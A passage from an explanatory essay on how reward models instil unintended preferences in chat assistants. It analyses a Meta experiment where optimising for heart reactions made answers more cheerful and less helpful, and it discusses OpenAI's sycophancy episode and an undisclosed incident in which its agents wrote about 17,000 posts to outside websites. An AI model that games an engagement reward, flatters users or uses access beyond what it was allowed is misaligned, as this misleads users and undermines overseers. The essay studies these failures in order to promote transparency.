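However, goodbyes can account for little of the rise in hearts. They appeared in 2.1% more of the answers, and if each doubled the chance of a heart, Love Reactions would rise by about 2%. The most visible symptom of a reward's bias may therefore be a small part of its effect. Most of the gain must come from something else, probably the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues describe, since hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Length doesn't explain the gain, because the Love reward was only weakly correlated with it and answers became 2% shorter in the most optimised version.

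Whether this was over-optimisation depends on what Meta wanted. The predicted and actual numbers of hearts rose together, so there was no over-optimisation if Meta wanted hearts. The result looks worse if the aim was helpfulness. Han and colleagues report a 16% fall in the helpfulness score, but the percentage means little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. The absolute fall was 0.25, which by the Bradley–Terry formula corresponds to the original version winning about 56% of comparisons on helpfulness. Another reward model produced the helpfulness score, so that model's biases could affect the result.

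The lower score may also reflect a smaller gain in helpfulness rather than a decline, because all three versions were being trained for helpfulness at the same time. Han and colleagues suggest that a larger weight on hearts left less room to improve it. Independent judgments of quality throughout training would show whether it fell or just rose less. The experiment still gives much stronger evidence about causes than OpenAI's accounts do, because only the weight on the Love reward changed. But it tests the whole reward, not the preference for goodbyes or for a cheerful tone separately. The researchers suggest, but did not test, rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which might permit a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in reply to a greeting.

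### What reaches the public

These accounts show that unintended preferences can get through a large company's training and testing, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. OpenAI explained the sycophancy after users had experienced it for several days. It explained the goblins in the same week that the odd instruction became public through a Codex file OpenAI had posted on GitHub. The public would probably not hear about a habit that OpenAI found and removed before launch, or about one that nobody noticed.

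Companies can also leave out cases they do know about. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in September that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its AI agents wrote to outside websites. Outside researchers had traced about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI has since adopted a framework for publishing such reports sooner. According to Pearl's *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’* (2026), the company intends to publish whether or not it has fully explained or fixed the behaviour, and it released six reports with the announcement. These incidents involve deception and misuse of access more than style, so the framework may do little to get cues like the goblins disclosed, which OpenAI at first did not think worth much attention.

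Earlier publication would make the record more complete, but explaining a case would still require a comparison like Meta's, with and without the suspected reward. Outsiders can't run that comparison for ChatGPT because they don't have the reward or the training data.
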